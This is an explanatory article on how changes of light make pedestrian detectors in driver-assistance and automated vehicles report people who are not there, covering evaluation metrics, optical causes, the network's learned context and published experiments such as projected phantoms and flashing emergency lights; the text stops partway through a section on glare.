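# False pedestrian detections caused by changes of light, and what they mean for the safety of self-driving vehicles

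## What is a spurious pedestrian detection, and how is it counted?

Many cars have a camera behind the windshield and a program, called an object detector, that locates people, vehicles and signs in the camera's images. Other software uses these reports to warn the driver, to brake or, in a driverless vehicle, to plan the whole journey. A spurious pedestrian detection is a report of a pedestrian where there is none. Engineers also call it a false positive, a ghost or a hallucination. The opposite error, a missed detection or false negative, leaves a real pedestrian unreported. Light affects both errors because a camera records only light. A shadow, a low sun or a headlight beam changes the image even when the objects in the street stay the same.

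In *Phantom of the ADAS* (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) produced such a case on purpose by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto a road. Nobody was in front of the Tesla Model X whether the projector was on or off, but with it on, the car detected a person and braked. The two scenes differed only in the light that fell on the asphalt. It is harder to establish whether ordinary sunlight and street lighting have the same effect, and how often, and the answer depends a good deal on how false detections are counted.

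### From image to boxes

Current detectors are neural networks that learn from images in which human annotators have drawn a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each pedestrian. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of over 47,300 such images from 31 European cities, in which annotators marked more than 238,200 people.

The network first converts the pixels of a new image into features, which are numbers that record how strongly certain learned patterns (edges, outlines, textures) occur in each region. It then derives candidate boxes from the features. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN lay preset boxes of several sizes and shapes over the image. The first stage sorts them into foreground and background, and the second classifies the foreground boxes and adjusts their edges. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD classify without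 sorting first. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) use a design without preset boxes, which predicts each pedestrian's centre and height directly.

Detectors of every design give each candidate box a confidence score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the features inside the box resemble those of pedestrians in the training images. The score is not a measured probability that a person is there.

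A detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around one person. A routine called non-maximum suppression removes the extras. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Braun and colleagues found that the routine sometimes deleted the box around one of two people walking close together, and sometimes left two boxes on a single person in an unusual pose.

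In the last step, the detector passes on the boxes that score above a detection threshold and drops the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.49 has no more effect on the car than one that scores 0.01. An engineer chooses the threshold after the network is trained.

### Matching boxes to people

To find out which boxes are right, a tester compares them with the annotators' boxes. No two rectangles will agree to the pixel, so the usual test is their overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU):

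$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by at least one of them}}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A pedestrian detection usually needs an IoU above 0.5 to count as a match. This is stricter than it sounds, because a box of exactly the right size that is a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.5 and fails to match.

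Each labelled person can be matched to only one box. When several boxes qualify, Braun and colleagues choose the one with the highest score, while Feifel and colleagues choose the one with the best overlap. Any unmatched box counts as a false positive, and any unmatched person as a missed detection.

Without this one-to-one matching, a score can mix spurious detections with missed ones, as happened in a laboratory study of light. Hanji, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *HDR4CV*, built a model street with miniature pedestrians, photographed it from the same 100 camera positions under four arrangements of lamps, and ran the detector YOLOv3 on the images. They used its detections in even light as the reference. For the other lights, they merged all the boxes in an image into one area and computed its overlap with the merged reference boxes. As the camera moved along the street, the overlap averaged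 0.71 in simulated night, 0.76 in light of harsh contrast and 0.88 in glare, where 1 would mean that the light made no difference. The study shows that light alone alters what a detector reports, but the score can't be used to count invented pedestrians, because it falls both when a new object appears in the detector's output and when one disappears.

### Counting without true negatives

In medicine, a test's false positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly identifies as ill, so calculating it requires the number of healthy people. For object detection, the calculation would require counting the places where no pedestrian stood and the detector correctly reported none, and there is no sensible way to do that. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) explains that a perception system outputs a list of objects, which represents absence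 only implicitly. Counting empty rectangles instead would not help, because an image of 1920 by 1024 pixels has room for nearly a trillion of them, and every detector would then have a false positive rate of practically zero.

Testers therefore divide by the number of images. The two basic quantities are

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{missed people}}{\text{all labelled people}}, \qquad \text{FPPI} = \frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{images}}$$

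where FPPI stands for false positives per image. FPPI depends on what the images happen to contain. A detector will produce fewer false positives on an empty motorway than in a shopping street full of mannequins and posters, so a comparison of two lights means little unless the streets are the same.

An invented example shows how the quantities behave. A detector examines five images that contain six people between them.

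| Image | Contents | Boxes and their confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two people | 0.95 and 0.60, one on each person |
| 2 | One person | 0.85 on the person; 0.40 half a body-width to the side |
| 3 | No people; a poster of a woman | 0.70 on the poster |
| 4 | Two people, one in deep shade | 0.90 on the first; 0.35 on the one in the shade |
| 5 | One distant person; the shadow of a tree | 0.45 on the shadow; none on the person |

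At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds four of the six people and reports one false positive, the poster. The miss rate is 2/6, or 0.33, and FPPI is 1/5, or 0.2. With the same network and a threshold of 0.3, the detector also finds the person in the shade, which halves the miss rate to 0.17. But it reports two more false positives, the misplaced box and the shadow of the tree, which triples FPPI to 0.6.

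### The log-average miss rate

Because every threshold gives a different pair of numbers, a comparison at one threshold can flatter either of two detectors. Benchmarks get round this by sweeping the threshold from high to low and reading off the miss rate at nine fixed values of FPPI, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. The log-average miss rate is the geometric mean of the nine readings:

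$$\text{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln m_i\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the miss rate at the $i$-th value of FPPI or, if the detector doesn't produce that exact value, at the nearest lower value it does produce. Because the mean is geometric, halving the miss rate at any of the nine points lowers it by the same factor. In the invented example, the miss rate is 0.5 at the six lowest points (where even one false positive in five images is too many), 0.33 at the next two and 0.17 at the last, so the log-average miss rate is 0.40. Real detectors do much better. On the daytime images of EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues measured log-average miss rates of 7.3% for their best version of Faster R-CNN and 8.5% for YOLOv3, counting only people more than 40 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed.

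The log-average miss rate is a reasonable way to rank detectors on a common set of images, but it has a serious defect as a measure of the effect of light. Suppose the sun sinks and the shadow in image 5 takes on a more human outline, so that its score rises from 0.45 to 0.55 while all the other scores stay the same. A car with its threshold at 0.5 now reports two pedestrians who do not exist instead of one, so its FPPI has doubled. The log-average miss rate is still 0.40, because it depends only on the order in which the scores rank the boxes, and the shadow is sixth both before and after. The benchmark shifts the threshold for each set of images until FPPI reaches the prescribed values, whereas a detector on the road keeps the same threshold when the light changes.

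Detectors' confidence scores change with the light, at least for vehicles. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of flashing emergency lights, found that confidence in detecting a car fluctuated at the frequency of the flashes.

The defect also affects comparisons of day and night. When Braun and colleagues trained a detector on daytime images alone, its log-average miss rate was 14.5% by day and 33.4% by night. The increase is surely due in part to the detector overlooking people in the dark, but false detections may also have contributed, because the measure expresses every kind of deterioration as missed people. If the night images had produced many high-scoring boxes on lamp posts, the benchmark would have raised the threshold to hold FPPI down, and real pedestrians would have been counted as missed as a result. Separating the two errors requires the miss rate and FPPI by day and by night, both measured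 at a single threshold fixed in advance.

### Ghosts and badly placed boxes

FPPI also gives every false positive the same weight, even though some are more serious than others. In the example, the misplaced box in image 2 counts as much as the poster, although a car that brakes for it is braking for someone who is really there. Feifel and colleagues therefore divide false positives into three categories. In a scale error, the box is too large or too small, but its centre is in the right place to within a fifth of the person's width and height. In a localization error, the centre is further off, but the box still overlaps a labelled person with an IoU of at least 0.25. All other false positives are ghost detections, which have no connection with any pedestrian. They consider these by far the most disruptive for an automated vehicle.

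Only the ghosts are spurious detections in the strict sense. At the lower threshold, the example's three false positives are one localization error and two ghosts. It therefore has 0.4 ghosts per image, compared with 0.6 false positives per image. The difference is similar in real data. Braun and colleagues sorted the false positives of Faster R-CNN by whether they touched a labelled person or a region exempt from scoring. The false positives that touched one made up about 60% of the total at a very low threshold and about 40% at a very high one. A published FPPI figure may therefore overstate the number of ghosts by a factor of about two.

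Separating the categories can change which detector looks best. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, eleven on each of four network designs, and tested them on CityPersons, another collection of street scenes. One design was clearly best by the ordinary log-average miss rate, averaging 9.1% against 11.6% for the weakest. They then considered only ghost detections and unobstructed people within 22 metres, the distance in which a car at 30 km/h could stop on a slippery road. The same two designs scored 1.6% and 1.9%, with confidence intervals that overlapped almost entirely, and the design that had come second by the ordinary measure came last.

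They also looked for a workable threshold, defined as the highest one at which a detector still misses as few of these nearby people as it can. This threshold varied widely even between training runs of the same design, so each trained copy of a network needs its own. Detectors with better log-average miss rates did not tend to produce fewer ghosts at this threshold, and even the best result was 0.48 ghosts per image.

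### Borderline cases

Whether detecting a picture, reflection or projection of a person counts as a false positive depends on convention. Braun and colleagues examined the errors of Faster R-CNN at 0.3 FPPI and found that clothes, pictures of people and reflections in shop windows were among the main sources of confusion. They counted all of these as errors, with the application in mind, but labelled pictures and reflections separately so that others could exempt them. The choice matters most at high thresholds, because pictures and reflections made up a growing share of the remaining false positives as the threshold rose. This is to be expected, since a photograph of a person has the features of a person.

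When a detector reports a statue as a pedestrian, the label is wrong, but the statue is a solid object and a car about to hit it should brake. The detection is therefore spurious if the test measures whether objects are labelled correctly, but not if it measures whether obstacles are detected.

Some detections are also counted as false because the annotators missed a person. Braun and colleagues checked the detector's output by hand and found 230 real people whom the annotators had overlooked. They estimated the true number of omissions at 329, or only 0.7% of the pedestrians in the test images. But the test set has about 12,000 daytime images, so 0.3 FPPI amounts to some 3,600 false positives, and roughly one in sixteen of these would be a correct detection of a real person.

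The reverse mistake, a label with nobody in it, also occurs. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) used nuScenes, a dataset that stores people as three-dimensional boxes. When they projected these boxes onto the front camera's images, boxes that belonged to the side cameras sometimes appeared there too, and they had to filter them out. If these boxes stay in, a detector that correctly reports nothing at such a spot is counted as missing a pedestrian.

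Wrong labels do further harm if they are in the training images, because the network learns from them. Braun and colleagues deliberately added false boxes to the training images and found no measurable damage when the boxes were placed at random and equal in number to a fifth of the real ones. But adding boxes equal to only a tenth of the real ones, on things that an immature detector had mistaken for people, raised the log-average miss rate from 9.4% to 12.7%.

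Hoss's checklist covers the decisions a tester has to make before classing detections as true or false. The tester must establish, among other things, what the reference sensors could detect, whether people behind an obstruction count, which areas beside the road matter, how near a detection must be to a labelled object, and how to line up two recordings in time. Practice differs on nearly all of these. The nuScenes tracking benchmark, for instance, matches a detection to a labelled object if their centres are within two metres of each other on the ground, and does not use IoU.

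For work on light, the entry on the reference sensors is the most important. If annotators label the same dark or dazzled image that the detector receives, they may miss people in it, and a detector that finds those people will have its correct detections counted as false positives. A separate sensor avoids this problem, as Hoss points out for adverse conditions in general. A second picture of the same scene in good light, which Hanji and colleagues used, also avoids it.

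### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much a spurious detection matters depends on who is driving. In driver assistance, a human drives and remains responsible, and functions such as automatic emergency braking step in only when a collision seems imminent. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the driver may still see them, but a false alarm interrupts someone who was driving well. Braun and colleagues therefore say that driver assistance must detect about 90% of pedestrians with a false alarm rate of essentially zero, which requires a high threshold. In automated driving without a driver, nobody can make up for a miss. This favors a lower threshold, which lets more spurious detections through.

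Benchmark figures are far from "essentially zero". *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 FPPI as a reasonable working point for a real system. The camera used for EuroCity Persons took 20 images a second, and at that rate 0.1 FPPI means two false positives every second. Even the strictest of the nine benchmark points, 0.01, means one every five seconds. A car that braked for each of them would be undriveable, so the downstream software has to require more than a single box, such as detection of the pedestrian over several images or confirmation by another sensor. It does not always require confirmation by another sensor. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the Tesla braked for their projected pedestrian because of a "better safe than sorry" policy of treating a figure detected by the camera as real even when the car's radar and ultrasonic sensors detect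 nothing.

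## How can a change of light make a pedestrian appear?

The projected pedestrian that stopped the Tesla is easy to explain, because the light on the asphalt had the shape of a person. Sunlight and street lamps seldom produce such a clear human shape. They cause a false detection when they change the image in a way that raises the score of some box above the detection threshold. Optics and electronics explain the change in the image quite fully, but the change in the score depends on what the network learned from its training images, and the evidence for that is more indirect.

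### From scene to pixel values

The value of a pixel depends on how much light reached one small area of the camera's sensor. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a method for designing a camera together with its exposure control, use the formula

$$I = E\,G\,\varphi$$

where $E$ is the exposure time, $G$ is the gain (electronic amplification) and $\varphi$ is the light arriving at the pixel. The sensor also adds noise, and it clips any value above the largest one it can store, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image.

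The light that reaches the camera from a surface equals the light falling on that surface multiplied by the share it reflects. The two factors cannot be separated from a single pixel. If direct sun is five times as bright as shade, a dark coat that reflects 10% of the light in the sun has the same pixel value as a pale wall that reflects 50% in the shade. For the same reason, the edge of a shadow on a uniform wall can produce the same step in pixel values as the edge of a dark object in front of the wall.

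Clipping destroys differences at the bright end of the scale. Surfaces that should have had the values 300, 600 and 2,000 all become 255, and later software cannot tell them apart. Noise does similar damage at the dark end. In Yan and colleagues' model, its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{G}{G_0}\,\sigma_p^2\, I + \left(\frac{G}{G_0}\right)^2 \sigma_r^2$$

where $\sigma_p$ stands for the randomness with which photons arrive, $\sigma_r$ for thermal noise, and $G_0$ for the gain at which the camera was calibrated. Doubling the gain doubles $I$ and quadruples the variance, so the typical size of the noise doubles too. A dim figure becomes brighter but no clearer. Doubling the exposure time works better, because the noise then grows by a factor of 1.4 at most, but anything that moves becomes more blurred.

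The camera's software then reworks the values. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detector for unprocessed sensor data, lists the usual operations: removing noise, filling in the colours that each pixel did not measure, balancing white, redistributing brightness and compressing the file. After this processing, the values are no longer proportional to the light. Noise removal can also erase fine structure, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones. Detectors nevertheless come to depend on the processing. The paper reports that ordinary detectors usually do worse when trained directly on raw images, partly because their designs and starting weights come from processed ones.

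### Light that adds shapes

Cast shadows are the most familiar way that light adds a new outline to an image. *Shadow Transfer* (Carlson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2019) points out that over a day the sun changes a street's shadows, shading, brightness and colour but not its geometry. The shadows are bluer than the sunlit surfaces around them. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a post 1.7 metres tall casts a shadow 1.7 metres long on level ground, but at 10 degrees the shadow is nearly 10 metres long. A shadow that falls toward the camera fills a tall, narrow strip of the image, and one that meets a wall stands upright. A person hidden behind a parked van can cast a shadow with a human outline.

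Headlights cast shadows too. A car's own headlights cast shadows away from its camera, so the shadows are largely hidden behind the objects that cast them. Oncoming headlights cast shadows toward the camera, and these sweep across the road as the other vehicle approaches. A wet road reflects lights as long vertical streaks. A detector could plausibly mistake such a streak for a standing figure, but this is an inference from the streak's shape.

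Some shapes originate inside the camera. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, explain that a small part of the incoming light bounces between the surfaces of the lens before it reaches the sensor. With a source as strong as the sun, the stray light becomes visible as flare and as polygons known as lens ghosts (no relation to the ghost detections of the previous section). An aperture with six sides produces hexagons. The source need not be in the picture. If it is at position $A$ and the centre of the image is $O$, the lens ghost appears at

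$$P = O - \frac{A - O}{r}$$

where $r$ is a constant for each lens ghost. With $r = 2$, a lamp 400 pixels to the right of the centre creates a lens ghost 200 pixels to the left of it. When the car turns, the lamp shifts in the image and the polygon slides across the street. Scratches from everyday use are another cause of flare, according to work that *PaniCar* cites, so an old camera may have flare that it did not have when new.

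An ordinary lens ghost is a patch of a single colour, and Man and colleagues needed a projector to put a recognisable picture into one. An ordinary ghost is therefore unlikely to make a detector report a pedestrian who isn't there. Most of the documented harm from flare is of other kinds. In sample images from *FlareX* (2025), flare hides bicycles and motorcycles from a detector, and in one case a detector labels bicycles as motorcycles until software removes the flare.

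Ma and Aelterman (2024), in *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving*, superimposed flare on 10,000 street images and ran the detector YOLOv5 on them. Under the most severe flare, most of the boxes it drew were on background, but their confidence scores were low. The relation between a box's score and its chance of being right varied with the strength of the flare. Adjusting the scores for the flare on each object raised average precision for cars, a summary measure of detection quality, by only 0.1% over all objects and by at most 1.5% under very severe flare. Their figures cover vehicles, traffic lights and traffic signs, and they did not count false pedestrian detections.

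### Light that removes detail

A low sun can push a whole region of the image to the clipping limit. Objects in front of it turn into silhouettes, and a post or a bollard loses the texture and colour that would distinguish it from a person. Colours can also become distorted before the image turns completely white. Wang and colleagues show a scene in which the green values saturate in bright areas while the red values still show the outlines of objects.

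Darkness also removes texture, which disappears into noise or into the smooth patches that noise removal leaves behind. Automatic exposure may not help, because most cameras set it by the average brightness of the image. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) shows a dim scene in which the camera compensated with a long exposure and a high gain. The area around the object was overexposed, the rest was noisy, and the detection failed. Missed detections like this one are the better documented result of darkness, but a false detection could arise in the same conditions if the lost details would have ruled out a person.

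At a tunnel exit, a camera's exposure lags behind the change in light because the camera sets it from the previous image. According to *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (2021), brightness can change by up to 120 decibels on the way into or out of a tunnel, which in camera engineering means a factor of a million. Yan and colleagues simulated the problem by switching a driving scene abruptly between night and day. When dark changed to bright, an exposure control that used only the average brightness of the previous image often produced saturated images. Controls based on neural networks avoided this by choosing more moderate settings. Changing from bright to dark did no more harm than constant darkness.

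Flickering lamps change the brightness of a scene from one image to the next. Many lamps switch on and off faster than the eye can follow, and a short camera exposure may catch them either on or off. The detector's scores can then change with the brightness, as they did for cars in the flashing light of emergency vehicles.

### What the network learned

A network learns about lamps and shadows only from its training images, and it can rely on any pattern in them that helps it match the annotators' boxes. Carlson and colleagues argue that the labelled images of real streets cover too few times of day, because collecting and labelling images spread evenly across the day would cost too much. A network trained on few images of long evening shadows has had few examples from which to learn that the shadows' edges do not belong to objects.

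They illustrate the result with DeepLab, a network that assigns a category to every pixel. When they applied it to photographs of the same street taken at different times, its output varied drastically between images only hours apart, especially where shadows and brightness had changed most. These few sample images do not show how often the network labelled a person where there was none.

*A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) describes an earlier test of older detectors by Wu and Tsotsos. Hanji and colleagues' model street isolated the effect of light, but this test varied the camera settings too. Wu and Tsotsos photographed five objects, including a bicycle and a chair, at seven levels of light, using 64 combinations of shutter speed and gain at each level, for 2,240 images in all. The performance of four detectors depended significantly on both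 the light and the camera settings, but the score used, mean average precision, again combines missed and spurious detections.

*A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) lists variations in lighting and weather among the sources of false positives in pedestrian detection. However, it offers this as motivation for a new method, not as a measured result.

### Detecting what is usually there

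A network also learns from its training images where objects tend to be. People stand on pavements and walk over crossings, so a person's surroundings are useful evidence, but they remain when the person is absent. In *Hallucination in Object Detection*, Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) tested whether surroundings alone can produce a detection. They used bicycles because it is obvious where a missing part should be.

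Researchers assembled DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 photographs, each of one bicycle in a similar position. Annotators drew boxes around 22 parts of each bicycle and recorded whether each part was intact, damaged, absent or occluded (hidden by something). Where a part was absent, they drew the box where it would most likely have been. The researchers trained three detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only parts that were intact or damaged. They then counted how often the detectors reported an absent or occluded part in the other 2,000.

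| Detector | Reported anywhere in the image | Roughly in the expected place (IoU 0.1) | Closely in the expected place (IoU 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 32% | 28% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 79% | 62% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 77% | 64% | about 20% |

The percentages are shares of all the parts counted as missing, but about two fifths of those parts were occluded rather than absent. They were on the bicycle, and some were partly visible. Even if RetinaNet and YOLOv3 detected every occluded part, they must also have reported about a third of the truly absent parts roughly where they would have been. Faster R-CNN may not have reported any absent parts, since the occluded parts could account for its whole 28%.

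RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had about the same average precision, so this usual measure did not reveal the difference between them. Kayhan and colleagues explain that false detections with low scores hardly affect average precision. They do not state the detection threshold behind their percentages, and a strict threshold might have removed many of the falsely detected parts.

The experiment did not vary the light, and streets are far less uniform than photographs of bicycles. It also does not show whether the detectors relied on the position in the image or on the neighbouring parts. It does show that a detector can place a well-fitting box on an object that isn't there. If the same tendency exists for people, a vertical shadow would not have to look as much like a person to trigger a detection beside a crossing as it would on a motorway.

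### High scores for unfamiliar images

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, studied a related weakness in newer detectors. They tested detectors trained on street scenes on images that contained none of the categories the detectors had learned, so every box was false. One set of 1,000 images showed objects that resembled those categories, and another 1,000 showed quite different objects or plain backgrounds. At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv10 produced 701 false boxes on the first set and 666 on the second. Faster R-CNN produced 2,576 and 1,634, and RT-DETR, a more recent transformer-type detector, produced 3,145 and 1,220.

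Many of these boxes were labeled as pedestrians. On roughly a thousand photographs of horses, a detector reported more than 1,000 pedestrians. The low threshold raised all these totals. YOLOv10's false boxes on the set of similar objects had an average score of about 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed many of them.

He and colleagues give two explanations. The more general one is that training teaches a detector to separate objects from background only in images like those in the training set. Training doesn't determine where the boundary lies for other images, so the detector can give them a high score more or less by accident.

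The other explanation comes from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a detection. The marked areas lay mainly on the body of the object in correct detections, but on edges, corners and background texture in false ones. Many false detections of birds, for example, occurred in pictures of green trees. He and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to detect a bird from either its features or its usual surroundings, so the surroundings alone could trigger a detection. Retraining the detectors to treat similar-looking objects as background removed most of the false detections, which supports this explanation. The maps come from a detector trained on everyday photographs, because the objects in street scenes were too small to analyse this way.

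These tests used unfamiliar objects and did not deliberately vary the light. Applying the result to a street at sunset requires assuming that unfamiliar light loosens the boundary as unfamiliar objects do. One observation by He and colleagues is consistent with this assumption. When they examined boxes that Faster R-CNN itself scored as more likely background than object, most were near the edge of the image, on small or partly hidden objects, or in difficult light. Most of these boxes were also false. But there was no comparison with the same scenes in good light, so this doesn't show that the light produced them.

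### How a small shift creates a whole pedestrian

The last step is arithmetic. Many detectors add up the evidence for an object in a single number $z$ and convert it into a confidence score $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The number $z$ is called the log-odds. It is 0 when the score is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it.

In an invented example, a roadside pole scores 0.30 as a pedestrian, which corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. In the evening, a shadow falls beside the pole and gives it something like a second leg. This adds 1 to the log-odds, raising them to 0.15 and the score to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector passed on nothing before the shadow appeared and now passes on a pedestrian with a position and a size. Software that receives only the box cannot determine how little the evidence changed.

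The same shift has very different consequences for other boxes:

| Score before | Score after adding 1 to the log-odds | Reported at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.23 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | Newly reported |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Reported before and after |

Only boxes that already score at least 0.27 can cross the threshold in this way. A patch of bare road with a score of 0.01 would need a shift of 4.6. If poor light instead lowers the log-odds by 1, a real pedestrian's score falls from 0.60 to 0.36, and the person disappears from the output. The size of the shift is an assumption, and a real shadow might raise the log-odds by more or less, or lower them.

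### Was the object always ambiguous?

One could object that the pole may be the cause of the false detection, since it looked somewhat like a person all along, and that the change of light was only the trigger.

False detections tend to fall on recognisable kinds of things. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) examined 402 false positives from an earlier detector and sorted them all into eleven visually distinct groups. It also found no apparent correlation between low contrast and a low score, so that detector's scores did not simply follow the quality of the light. *ICAFusion* (2023) reports a detector that mistook traffic signs and trees for people, and attributes the errors to their similar appearance combined with the low quality of the images.

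Anecdotes from the road are consistent with this pattern. Gizmodo's *Apparently Some of You Need a Halloween Reminder* collects videos in which a Tesla's screen shows pedestrians in a cemetery. A vase of flowers probably triggered the detection in one video and headstones at night in another, though nobody has established the cause in either case. A driver quoted in the same article said that the shadow of a bird had fooled a car. This claim concerns light, but it isn't evidence that the car detected a pedestrian.

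A detector may gain or lose borderline objects even when the light does not change. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) found that the number of objects detected in a still scene varied by up to 14%, even without the effects of video compression and lamp flicker. If a false pedestrian appears in a photograph taken in shade but not in one taken in sun, that is therefore weak evidence that the light caused it. To attribute the difference to the light, an experimenter needs many images in each light and a difference between the two lights that is larger than the variation within either.

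The objection fails, however, where there was no ambiguous object, as with the figure projected in front of the Tesla. A person's shadow on a bare road would be a natural equivalent. In these cases the light alone has to cause the detection, which in the example means shifting the log-odds by 4 or 5.

An experiment can distinguish a pole mistaken for a pedestrian from a false pedestrian on bare road. The experimenter records the same scene in both lights, finds each false pedestrian that appears in the second, and checks the detector's score for the same spot in the first. A score of 0.3 or 0.4 there indicates that the object was already ambiguous, while a score near zero indicates that the light created the figure. Ma and Aelterman had suitable pairs of images, with and without flare, but used them to measure how strong the flare was.

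Knowing whether a detector had low confidence before the light changed would help an engineer choose training images. A detector with low confidence on poles needs more images of poles, and will probably make the same mistake in other lighting and for reasons unrelated to light. If it classifies the road with high confidence until a shadow crosses it, the training images need a wider range of lighting rather than more poles.

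## What have experiments with light measured?

Researchers have projected figures onto roads, filmed flashing emergency lights, darkened photographs and moved a simulated sun around a virtual street. Their results suggest that darkness over a whole scene mostly makes detectors miss people, while patches of light with their own edges can make detectors report objects that do not exist. The evidence on missed people is much stronger, because most of these experiments measured how many real objects a detector found, or how highly it scored them, and did not count false detections.

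These studies often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of labelled people whom the detector finds, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct. A detector with 97 correct reports and 3 false ones has a precision of 0.97. If it then finds only half as many people but still makes 3 false reports, its precision falls to 0.94, although it has made no new false detections. A small drop in precision is therefore weak evidence of extra false detections, and a count of false detections is better evidence.

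### Light in the shape of an object

On a closed road, a Tesla with its cruise control set at 18 miles per hour braked to 14 as it approached a projected image of a pedestrian. The demonstration does not show how often this would happen.

Nassi and colleagues measured how often a Tesla detected stop signs that appeared in videos for between a twenty-fourth of a second and a full second. The car detected every sign that stayed visible for more than 416 milliseconds. In another test, the car stopped when a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a television screen, which stood in for a billboard. The timing matters for ordinary light too, because a tree's shadow or a reflection on a wet road can easily stay in view for half a second, long enough to appear in several successive images.

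Man and colleagues projected a picture into a lens ghost, which produced a false object without lighting any surface in the scene. With the projector on, YOLOv3 detected a stop sign where there was none. The camera's automatic exposure could strengthen the effect, because a bright source makes the camera darken the rest of the image, which makes the ghost stand out more.

The software assigned the category the experimenters intended in up to 100% of attempts, depending on the distance between projector and camera. The success rate fell sharply as the distance grew, because the picture became too coarse to recognise. At one metre the ghost could show about 32 by 32 points of the projected picture, and doubling the distance halves both numbers.

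### Telling a projection from an object

Nassi and colleagues attribute the Tesla's error to a lack of projections labelled as false in the training images. They therefore built a separate check, GhostBusters, which examines an object after the detector has found it. Four small neural networks each receive different information about the object, and a fifth combines their outputs to classify the object as real or false.

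| Network | What it receives | What can give a projection away |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the object masked out | A road sign in the middle of the road or in the sky |
| Surface | The object in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The brightness of the object's pixels | More light than a real sign would reflect |
| Depth | The movement of pixels between successive images | All parts shifting together, like points on a flat surface |

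The researchers trained the check on road signs they had filmed at night, some real and some projected onto nine different surfaces. In a test on 5,108 further images, it caught 99.4% of the projected signs with its threshold set so that it rejected no real ones. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. When the researchers added the check to seven sign detectors, the share of projections accepted as real signs fell from about 90% to under 1%. Checking one sign took 1.2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is fast enough for driving.

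The researchers chose the threshold so that no real signs would be wrongly rejected, which makes that result less reassuring than it seems. Even if an independent test of 5,108 real signs had found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,700. Wrong rejections matter more for pedestrians than for signs, because the check would make the system disregard a real person it had correctly detected.

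The results may also differ for pedestrians in other ways. The depth network could well do better with pedestrians than with signs, because a real person stands in front of the background and shifts against it as the car moves, whereas a real sign is as flat as a projected one. It might also recognise a shadow lying flat on the road. The light network would probably help less with shadows, because it learned to notice objects that are too bright, and a shadow is darker than its surroundings.

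### Light that flashes

The experiments in *PaniCar* examine failures to detect vehicles, not false detections of pedestrians. Sixteen crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles prompted the work. The researchers mounted emergency lights on an ordinary car, filmed it with the lights off and then on, and ran four detectors on every image.

All four detectors scored the car above 0.9 with the lights off. When the lights were on, the scores varied widely, and those of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD dropped below 0.4 at times. In two images from the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, SSD scored the same car at 0.98 with the lights off and at 0.03 with them on. Scores also varied widely in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone.

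The size of the effect depended on the lights. Under blue lights, Faster R-CNN still scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of the images. Under red and blue lights, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. Tracking programs, which link detections from one image to the next, did not make up for the losses.

Darkness made the scores swing more widely. The researchers filmed a car every 15 minutes as daylight faded. With the lights flashing, the lowest score Faster R-CNN gave the car was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in the darkest. With the lights off and the car five metres away, the scores stayed high even in the dark. In this test, the low scores came from the combination of a dark scene and a strong local light.

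The researchers used publicly available detectors because they had no access to Tesla's, so the experiments do not establish why the Teslas crashed. The researchers also tracked only the car's score. If flashing light can lower a real car's score from 0.98 to 0.03, it might also raise the score of a lamp post or a patch of wall, but they did not test for that.

### Glare

The clearest count of false detections under a change of light comes from *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tested detectors that search for missing people in drone images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani altered the images to imitate nine effects of disasters, including darkness, smoke, dust, rain and glare from water, at three strengths each. The alterations didn't move the people in the images, so the original labels remained valid. The researchers chose each detector's threshold once, on unaltered images, and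 kept it for all the altered ones.

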